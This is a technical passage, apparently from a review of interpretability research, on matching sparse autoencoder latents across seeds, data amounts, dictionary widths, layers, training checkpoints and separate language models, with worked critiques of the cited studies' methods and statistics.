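½(e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)

½(e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)

These are also perpendicular to each other and span the same four-dimensional space, but each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each of the originals, so none of the four latents has a match at a cut-off of 0.7. Matching by activation correlation instead would probably not help, because latents that detect different mixtures also tend to fire on different tokens.

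Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable latents from different seeds lie in a similar subspace. They took the main directions of the unstable latents' decoder vectors in one dictionary and measured how well those directions described the unstable latents in another. The borrowed directions did almost as well as the second dictionary's own. But by their measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A subspace the size of the unstable one would contain about 60% of a random vector's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising.

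In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues note that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

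How much instability there is depends heavily on the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

ReLU dictionaries have the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise, since it explains nearly as much variance as TopK and has about a third as many unstable latents. Longer training helps only up to a point, as the unstable share of latents in the TopK dictionaries levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

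Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of the latents reappeared across seeds, although many of the latents still received labels that predicted well when they fired. Checking whether latents reappear across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that automatic labels miss.

### Less data, or different data

Two autoencoders can also differ because they saw different amounts of text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

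| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of on each token. A latent has the "same partner" if its encoder and decoder assignments agree, and it is "shared" if both cosines also exceed 0.7. At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents have the same partner under both assignments, but hardly any closely resemble it. In one ReLU pair that also agrees without a close resemblance, one latent's label is about the word "average" and statistics, and the other's is about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

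The agreement on partners may be partly an artefact of shared initialisation. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With 16,384 latents or more, that would be very unlikely if the autoencoders had been initialised independently, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Latents with the same index would then have started from the same vector, and a slight remaining similarity could be enough for both assignments to pair them, even if they now respond to different things.

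The effect of less data is also hard to separate from the effect of less training. The paper describes the number of optimisation steps as fixed, but also says that training uses each selected activation once. At its batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches.

Autoencoders can reconstruct well without learning the same latents. By 25 million tokens, the autoencoders' reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, while most latents still had no close match. The paper proves that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually converge on the full-data one, but only under certain assumptions, including that the loss has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If several ways of dividing up a subspace fit equally well, as Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, that assumption fails,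 and more data may never determine which one an autoencoder learns.

Matching depends on the content of the training text as well as its amount. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders of 16,384 latents on five different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so each activation belongs to a text rather than a token. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection when compared by direction, and between 22% and 61% when compared by activation. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, had a match rate of at most 15% on the same test, and usually close to zero. Latents that fired often in both collections were more likely to match.

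### Do matched latents do the same thing?

All of the seed comparisons above rely on decoder or encoder vectors. Li's removal tests on image models show how far such matches can be trusted. In his three settings, only pairs with both cosines above 0.7 had nearly the same effect, and 59%, 79% and 89% of those pairs did. When Li instead paired each latent with a random other latent's partner, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

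A latent might fail this test because the second dictionary splits its role among several latents. To check, Li fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second dictionary's latents to match the first latent's contribution, then removed the whole combination. In the three settings, 2,048, 1,222 and 544 pairs had at least one low cosine, and the weighted sums passed for at most 11 of them in each setting. So even if two dictionaries cover the same subspace, a fixed combination of one dictionary's latents may not reproduce a latent in the other, because the combination must add the right amount on each input as well as point in the right direction.

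Li's results also suggest that dictionary width influences whether matched latents have similar effects, not only whether they have similar directions. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 latents per dictionary, but only 41% passed with 6,144. This is consistent with the lower match rates that Paulo and Belrose found in wider dictionaries.

### Stitching a larger dictionary into a smaller one

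When two dictionaries differ in width, some mismatches are expected even without randomness, because the larger one can use its extra latents for features that the smaller one missed or for finer versions of features that the smaller one already has. Bussmann and Leask introduced stitching in 2024 to distinguish these two cases. Stitching involves inserting a latent from the larger dictionary into the smaller autoencoder and checking whether the reconstruction improves.

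Let ε be the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error on a token, and u the inserted latent's contribution, which is its activation times its decoder vector. The new squared error is

‖ε − u‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε · u + ‖u‖²

so inserting the latent helps only if ε · u is more than half of ‖u‖². Suppose the latent has an activation of 10. If the smaller dictionary misses its feature completely, ε contains all of u, and the squared error falls by 100. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the feature, ε · u is zero, and the squared error rises by 100 because the reconstruction now counts the feature twice.

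For example, inserting a dollar latent into a dictionary that already has a general money latent would probably make the reconstruction worse. The right swap replaces the money latent with the latents for all the currencies, because the dollar latent alone would leave the others uncovered.

Bussmann and Leask found that adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one generally improved the smaller one's reconstruction if the latents had no close decoder match there, and generally made it worse if they did. An unmatched latent can therefore represent something new. If it has high necessity with a reasonably rare latent in the smaller dictionary, it may instead be a finer version of that latent. Measuring necessity takes less compute than stitching, which can then test whether the smaller autoencoder already reconstructs the content.

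### Latents that persist as the dictionary grows

A natural worry is that larger dictionaries keep splitting latents into ever finer pieces, so that nothing in a small dictionary survives. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They linked two latents if their score was at least 0.7, then found the one-to-one matching with the most pairs. A latent counted as persistent if it had a match at every larger width. As a control on the decoder comparison, they repeated the test with the Pearson correlation of the latents' activations. The results for dictionaries of 4,096 latents were:

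| Embedding model | Persistent by decoder cosine | Persistent by Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 72.6% | 59.7% |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron 8B | 69.4% | 66.4% |

For Gemini, the share of the smaller dictionary's latents that have a match in the larger one differs by 13 percentage points depending on the score used. But most have a match under either score, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all latents eventually split.

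Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which every embedding is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of width m recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts in which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks. The list of recovered features therefore gets longer, starting with the most common, and no feature drops off it. The guarantee itself is modest. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, it covers a number of latents proportional to the square root of the width, which is only 64 for a width of 4,096. The observed persistence of about 70% fits the theory but goes far beyond what it guarantees, so other theories could fit it too.

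This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that a smaller share of latents match across seeds in wider dictionaries, because the number of matched latents can grow while their share falls. For example, if 3,000 of 4,096 latents matched at one width and 12,000 of 32,768 matched at another, the number would quadruple while the share fell from 73% to 37%. Common features could be stable at every width, with most of the unmatched latents being the rarer ones that a wider dictionary adds.

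Persistence also depends on which dictionary it is measured from. Under one-to-one matching, a dictionary of 4,096 latents can match at most about 3% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072, even if every latent in the smaller one has a match.

Some general latents disappear at medium widths and return at larger ones. With 512 latents, one Gemini latent responds to text beginning with the letter "a". It fires on 88% to 100% of the cases for each of four beginnings: "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the most general "a" latent still fires on every "ah" but on only 24% to 39% of the other three, which now have separate latents. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent again fires on at least 93% of each, and all four beginnings also have separate latents. Matching only neighbouring widths would therefore fail to link the general latent at 512 to the one at 131,072.

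The gap may have more to do with sparsity than width. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the gap went away. An autoencoder that can use only a few latents per text saves one by merging "a" and "ab" into a single latent. Two dictionaries with different L0 values could therefore appear to split or merge features that are the same in both.

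These results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Matching two dictionaries of 4,096 latents trained from different seeds would also help. If they too shared only 70% of their latents, the larger dictionaries might not have lost any latents.

### Scoring a parent and its child

Splitting leaves pairs of a general latent and a specific one, or a parent and child. A symmetric correlation misses many of them because it counts the parent's other firings against the pair. In the earlier example, the money latent's 9,000 firings on other currencies hold its Pearson correlation with the dollar latent down to 0.32. The rarer the child, the worse this gets:

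| Child's share of the parent's firings | Highest possible Pearson | Share of the child's firings that the parent covers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 100% |

At a cut-off of 0.7, only the first of these pairs would count as a match. A cut-off of 0.1 would also include the last pair, along with many pairs that overlap only slightly.

The remedy is to compare the latents only where the child fires. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, do this in an autoencoder that learns a graph of parents and children while it trains. A child can have no parent, one or several. Their first condition is coverage, the share of the child's firings on which all its proposed parents fire. With one parent, this is the necessity score from earlier, applied within a single dictionary. The second condition compares what the latents write:

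S = 1 − E[ ‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² | child fires ] / E[ ‖z_c d_c‖² | child fires ]

Here z_c and d_c are the child's activation and decoder vector, z_p and d_p are those of a parent, and the sum runs over the proposed parents. The expectation E averages over only the activations on which the child fires, so the 9,000 other-currency tokens do not affect the score.

For a single parent, Li's formula for the difference between two contributions turns this into

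S = 2rcρ − r²

with r, c and ρ measured only where the child fires, and r as the parent's strength divided by the child's. If the money and dollar latents write the same direction with equal strength on dollar tokens, S is 1, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.32. If the cosine between their decoder vectors is 0.8, S is 0.6. Unlike Pearson correlation, the score depends on scale. A parent that tracks its child perfectly but fires twice as strongly scores 0.

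Scoring all the parents together can reveal a relationship that no single pair shows. Suppose a latent for French wine writes an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, "France" and "wine". If the France and wine latents each supply one half, each scores 0.5 alone, but together they score 1.

A score of 1 is not ideal, however, because the parents would then write everything that the child does. Shen and colleagues add a third condition to exclude redundant children. On activations where the child and its parents all fire, they compare the reconstruction error using the parents alone with the error after adding the child:

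gain = (error with parents − error with parents and child) / error with no latents

If the errors are 60, 45 and 100, the gain is 0.15. A child that exactly copies its parents has a gain of 0, so a good child must resemble its parents and also have a positive gain.

Shen and colleagues apply these scores within one dictionary, but the formulas would also work for a child in a wide dictionary and parents in a narrow one, since the decoder vectors of both share the same coordinates. Coverage could also be used between layers, but the second score would depend on the directions staying the same from one layer to the other. In either case, coverage needs the same check against the parents' overall firing rate as necessity does.

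### A baseline for change between layers

Match rates between dictionaries for the same layer give a baseline for how many latents will seem to disappear even when the model has changed nothing. Suppose 30% of the latents at layer 5 have a match at layer 6, so 70% seem to disappear. If only 42% have a match in a second dictionary for layer 5, then 58% would be missing even without a change of layer. The difference is 12 percentage points, or 29% of the 42% that a second dictionary could be expected to find, so the 30% match rate doesn't imply that the model drops 70% of its features.

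The calculation assumes that another seed would also find the latents that have a match at the next layer. This seems roughly right for GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that next-layer matches occur mostly among stable latents. If a latent is unstable, a missing match is therefore weak evidence that the feature has disappeared. With several seeds at each layer, one could keep only the stable latents at layer 5 and look for each in all the layer 6 dictionaries. A stable latent with no match in any of those dictionaries would be a good candidate for a feature that the model has changed or dropped.

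One can also make the dictionaries more reproducible before comparing layers. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder of the same width.

A baseline is only useful if the comparisons within and between layers use the same score, cut-off, width, L0, type of autoencoder and training data. Peng and colleagues' results for Gemini show how much the score alone can matter, so a baseline from decoder cosines can't simply be subtracted from a match rate based on correlations. If the shared seed of the Gemma Scope autoencoders raises the match rate between layers, a baseline from different seeds would be too low by comparison and make the model seem to change less than it does.

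For GPT-2 small, seed dependence probably can't explain why turnover rises in the later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents in GPT-2 increases with depth, so randomness in training should interfere less with matching in late layers. However, their dictionaries differed from those of Balcells and colleagues, and their test was looser. To find out how much of the 80% turnover comes from the model, one would have to train a second dictionary for each late layer and match it to the first at the same Pearson cut-off of 0.95.

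## Matching latents across training checkpoints and models

When two autoencoders take input from the same layer of the same model, any difference between their dictionaries comes from the autoencoders. Between training checkpoints or separate models, the activations differ too, but activation correlation still works. Stecher and colleagues used it to follow latents through the training of two language models, and Lan and colleagues used it to pair latents from different models.

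### Why activations are the safer measure

Training updates every weight in a model, so the direction that represents "panic" at step 1,000 may represent something else at step 143,000. A low cosine between decoder vectors from the two checkpoints could mean that the feature has disappeared or only that its direction has changed. This change can make a dictionary trained on one checkpoint useless on another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports tests on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, which turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. An autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones.

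Comparing firing patterns avoids this problem, because both checkpoints can process the same text and Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the coordinates. But a low correlation can reflect differences between the autoencoders as well as changes in the model.

### Following latents through Pythia's training

Pythia is a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints per training run. Stecher and colleagues used seven of them, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, for the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint they trained a separate TopK autoencoder on each of four layers. They then followed the latents in each layer like this:

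1. Run the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and its autoencoder, and keep the latents that fire on at least 100 tokens. These count as alive.
2. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total Pearson correlation.
3. Accept a match only if its correlation is at least 0.5.
4. Count a living latent with no match at the previous checkpoint as a birth, and one that drops out without a match at the next as a death.
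5. Chain the accepted matches into lineages.

Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps, and about another tenfold over the rest of training. The spacing of the checkpoints exaggerates this fall. Separately trained autoencoders differ even on identical activations, so every transition between checkpoints will produce some false births. If each transition produced the same number of births, the rate per step would still fall 33-fold, because there is one transition in the first 1,000 steps and only four in the last 133,000. The reported fall is about 400-fold overall, so births probably did slow down, but by less than that. Matching two autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same checkpoint would show how many false births to subtract.

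A latent counts as a "persistent carrier" if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model has 51 persistent carriers, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000, when it still predicted text badly. The larger model has 49, of which 29 were present at that step. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the model appears to settle on these latents in the first 1% of training.

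Part of this follows from the definition, since a lineage that covers four of the six checkpoints has to begin by step 40,000. As a check, Stecher and colleagues tried stricter rules for the smaller model. The share of lineages present at step 1,000 rose from 73% to 86% when they required five checkpoints, and to 100% when they required six, since a lineage that covers all six must include step 1,000. The number present at that step was 37 under every rule, so the share rose only because the total shrank.

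The stated definition may also be incomplete. In the smaller model, 43% of the quarter of latents with the most varied firing at step 1,000 had lineages that reached the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. Since 3,198 latents were alive at step 1,000, the top quarter alone should supply about 340 lineages that cover all six checkpoints, not 37. According to an appendix, the carriers also have many other latents' firings nested inside their own, which might explain the gap. If so, the group was selected for breadth as well as persistence.

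### What the method can't follow

The analysis excludes most latents because they fire too rarely. Each autoencoder for the smaller model has 49,152 latents with 32 active per token, so the average latent fires on about 13 of the 20,000 tokens, far below the required 100. At the last checkpoint, only 2,408 of the 196,608 latents across the four layers (1.2%) counted as alive. A rare latent could therefore persist through all of training without appearing in the results.

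The autoencoders were also trained on only 256,000 activation vectors, in 4,000 batches of 64 (an appendix gives 128,000 vectors), whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. At 256,000 vectors, the average latent fires only about 170 times during training. Briefly trained dictionaries tend to agree poorly even when the activations are the same, so noise could have ended many lineages. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other initialisations, the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, but this doesn't establish that the same latents persisted each time.

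A count of latent deaths can be misleading. In layer 11 of the smaller model, the number of living latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, although the model's overall loss kept improving. The layer's activations had become concentrated in a few directions, with about 13 effective dimensions by the end of training. The autoencoder was left with 37 latents that fired on every token, and ten times as much training data gave 38. The deaths followed a real change in the activations, but they don't show that the model lost hundreds of separate features.

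### Firing patterns settle before directions

At step 1,000, the long-lived latents' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final ones. Their decoder vectors' cosine similarity with the final decoder vectors was still close to random, and rose over the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a latent's function settles before its direction.

The matching rule makes this result more likely. A lineage continues only while successive firing patterns correlate at 0.5 or more, but there is no similar requirement for directions. A latent whose direction settled first while its firing pattern kept changing therefore could not join the group. A fairer test would also build lineages using the cosine similarity of decoder directions and check how much the firing patterns changed within those lineages.

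To find out whether the later change in direction matters, Stecher and colleagues put the persistent latents' decoder vectors from step 1,000 into the final autoencoders. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats per token in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. An increase of 0.96 nats means the probability given to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.6 on average. Removing the latents raised the loss slightly less, by 0.90 and 0.52 nats.

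Li's formula may explain why the swap could be worse than removal. If the old and new vectors are perpendicular, and strength and firing stay the same, the squared difference between the two contributions is twice the squared size of the original. Removing the latent gives half that squared difference. The swap therefore confirms that the final directions matter, but because a wrong direction does harm of its own, the test can't measure how much of the latents' importance developed after step 1,000.

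### A graph of nested firings

Stecher and colleagues also linked latents whose firings were nested. They drew an edge from a broader latent u to a narrower latent v if the necessity score defined earlier, the share of v's firings on which u also fires, was high enough and the edge reappeared in at least 80% of 30 resamples of the tokens. By the end of training, paths along these edges led from persistent latents to 64% of living latents in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one. They describe the persistent latents as seeds that recruit later ones.

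Nested firing is weak evidence of recruitment. One condition is supposed to exclude overlap due to chance:

(share of v's firings on which u fires) / (firing rate of u × firing rate of v) > 2

If u and v are independent, the share equals u's firing rate. The ratio is then 1 divided by v's firing rate, so it exceeds 2 whenever v fires on fewer than half of all tokens. As printed, the condition excludes almost nothing, and the filtering depends on the cut-off on the share. Dividing by u's firing rate alone would give the usual comparison with chance.

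The paper traces in detail one hierarchy that starts from a layer 8 latent for words such as "if" and "however" at the start of a sentence. The method is supposed to draw edges only towards later layers, but this latent's direct descendants include some at layers 2 and 5. The model computes those layers first, so the layer 8 latent can't have caused those descendants to fire. One descendant responds to words such as "brew" and "crowned". Only 0.4% of the 916 edges in the smaller model's graph of persistent latents connect latents that share at least half of their eight strongest tokens. Most edges therefore seem to reflect words that occur in similar contexts, not a general feature and a special case of it.

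### Predicting which latents will last

If firing patterns settle early, the latents that will persist should be predictable at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression on six properties measured at that step. The most useful were how widely a latent fires and how many other latents nest inside it. Given one latent that would persist and one that would not, the regression ranked the persistent one higher 80% of the time for the smaller Pythia and 83% for the larger.

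The regression is less useful for finding individual latents. Only 37 of the smaller model's 3,198 living latents at step 1,000 became persistent carriers. The 37 latents with the highest predicted scores included just four of them, though that is about nine times as many as expected by chance. Latents that fire widely are also more likely to stay above the floor of 100 tokens, so the regression may partly predict which latents the method can follow.

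### Removing the persistent latents

To test whether these latents matter to the model, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from the four layers at once and compared the result with removing a similar number of latents from two other groups. Latents in the first group had many others nested inside them but had not persisted. Latents in the second, called leaves, had none nested inside them but fired about as often as the persistent ones. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

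| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent latents clearly matter more than either comparison group. In the smaller one, the intervals for the persistent and non-persistent groups overlap widely. If the two measurements were independent, the difference of 0.33 would have an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.82. Both groups were presumably tested on the same 32 passages, so an interval computed from the differences within each passage might be narrower, but the paper doesn't give one.

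Stecher and colleagues also report that removing the persistent latents harmed the smaller model about 91 times as much as removing the leaves. This ratio means very little, because the estimated harm from removing the leaves is close to zero and its sign is uncertain. If that harm were 0.12, the top of its interval, the ratio would be 7.5. In the larger model the ratio is only about 2.2, and removing the leaves did more harm than removing the broad latents that had not persisted. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high position in the hierarchy makes a latent important.

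The effect varies even among the smaller model's 51 persistent latents. Removing the 19 with the least interpretable labels, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which look most like meaningful features, raised it by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17), so they had no detectable effect as a group.

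### Starting each autoencoder from the previous one

Training a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint makes matching necessary. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid this step with a method called SAE-Track. They train an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then initialize each later autoencoder with the weights of the one before. In their main example, on Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 or 15 million. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so they compare latent 20242 at one checkpoint with latent 20242 at the next.

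That latent keeps the same index while its meaning narrows during training. At the start it fires on the word "firm" in different senses, including a firm threat and an oil firm. By the end, its strongest examples all refer to companies. If half of the occurrences of "firm" refer to companies and the latent is simply on or off, its first and last firing patterns correlate at about 0.71. A cut-off of 0.5 would treat them as the same latent, while a cut-off of 0.95 would count the death of one latent and the birth of another. Xu and colleagues also saw latents shift to quite different meanings, and warn that strict tracking from the first checkpoint to the last isn't feasible.

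They found that latents for single tokens exist from the start, while latents for broader concepts form gradually. Decoder vectors often kept drifting after a latent's meaning had settled. This agrees with later findings by Stecher and colleagues and doesn't depend on matching by correlation.

Inherited weights can also create continuity. If an autoencoder has divided a subspace in one of several equally good ways, its successors will probably keep that division, whereas independently trained autoencoders might each divide it differently. Keeping the division removes many false deaths but hides that the original latents were partly arbitrary. If the model drops a feature, brief further training of the autoencoder may leave the corresponding latent's decoder vector almost unchanged.

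Xu and colleagues justify the method by proving that the activations change by at most ηLG in one training step, where η is the learning rate, G is a limit on the size of the gradient and L is a limit on how fast activations change with the weights. Late in training, their checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between checkpoints is 5,000 times larger.

To check that the direction of tracking had not caused their results, they also ran the series backwards from the last checkpoint and saw the same overall trends, but a backward series inherits weights too. They also compared the final inherited autoencoder with one trained from scratch. The two had similar loss, explained variance and sparsity, but the seed comparisons showed that autoencoders can agree on all of these and still have different latents. Correlating the latents of the two final autoencoders would be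 a better test.

### Training one dictionary on several checkpoints

Another way to avoid matching is to train a crosscoder on several checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) do this in *Crosscoding Through Time* for versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. Their crosscoders have 16,384 latents and mostly cover three checkpoints at a time. For each token, with x_c as the activation vector at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes one set of activations for all the checkpoints:

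f = ReLU( Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc )

Each checkpoint has its own decoder vectors, as each layer does in the cross-layer crosscoders described earlier. To measure when a latent matters, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct word in tests of subject–verb agreement. They then calculate each checkpoint's share of the total:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

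In a crosscoder trained on Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a latent for prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the three checkpoints. Another latent, which detects "man", including in words like "manned", has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. This second latent seems to become useful, stop being useful and then become useful again. With a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, it might have looked as if one latent disappeared and an unrelated one appeared later.

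However, a crosscoder uses the same latent activation for every checkpoint, so a latent's firing patterns at any two checkpoints correlate perfectly by construction. A crosscoder therefore can't test whether firing settles before direction. It can also find a feature too early. Suppose the early model represents "of", "in" and "to" separately and has no feature for prepositions in general. The late checkpoint's activations can still turn on a preposition latent. The best early decoder vector for that latent is then roughly an average of the three word directions, which is not zero, so the latent will look shared between the checkpoints.

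The training penalty can cause the opposite mistake. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that it pushes a latent's decoder vector towards zero at models that don't share the feature. It can also do this where the feature is merely weak. If a latent should contribute an amount s at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder chooses a contribution u to minimise

(s − u)² + λu

the best choice is u = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 10 shrinks to 9.5, but one of 0.5 disappears, and the feature looks newly formed at the later checkpoint. The measure of effect that Bayazit and colleagues use has the same problem, because a latent with no decoder vector at a checkpoint can't have an effect there.

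### Pairing latents between models

Lan and colleagues could correlate latents' activations across separate models, which share neither coordinates nor a training history, because they chose pairs of models with the same tokenizer. With different tokenizers, one might keep "panicking" as a single token while the other splits it into "panic" and "king", so the two models' lists of activations would differ in length. One could compare activations only at the ends of words, where both models have processed the same text, but this would discard the activations in between. Lan and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tried pairing latents by meaning alone.

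After pairing latents by highest activation correlation and removing punctuation pairs, as described earlier, they also dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents shared a partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons.

Lan and colleagues then asked whether the paired latents' decoder vectors are arranged in the same way in both models. They used two measures that ignore rotation:

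- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two vectors within each model, then checks whether pairs that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

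Both measures depend on having the right pairs, so the baseline keeps the same latents but pairs them at random. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the 9B model, SVCCA was 0.70 with the matched pairs and 0.009 with random ones, while RSA was 0.195 and 0.0004 respectively. The matching is clearly informative, but the low RSA score means that the distances between latents agree only slightly. Middle layers generally had the highest scores. The paper's original 2024 title stated that autoencoders "reveal universal feature spaces". The revised version claims only weak universality, meaning that models learn similar arrangements without learning identical features.

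Beating random pairs is a fairly weak test, because every surviving pair shares at least one word and a high score could mean only that both models place related words close together. Lan and colleagues ran a harder test by shuffling pairs within a single topic. For 24 emotion latents in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 with the original pairs and 0.15 on average after shuffling. For 21 country latents in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.39 and 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Small groups also score higher by chance. The shuffled average was only 0.05 for 228 latents about time in the Pythia models.

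Filtering also has a large effect on the scores. For one pair of Pythia layers, SVCCA rose from 0.03 to 0.35 once Lan and colleagues removed latents that shared a partner. The quality of the dictionaries matters too. Two sets of autoencoders for the same model, Pythia-70m, trained on 100 million tokens from different seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between matching layers. Some pairs of different models scored higher than that, so a low score between two models may be due more to their autoencoders than to the models themselves. Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version scored much higher, at 0.84 for layer 12, and about half of the pairs remained after filtering.
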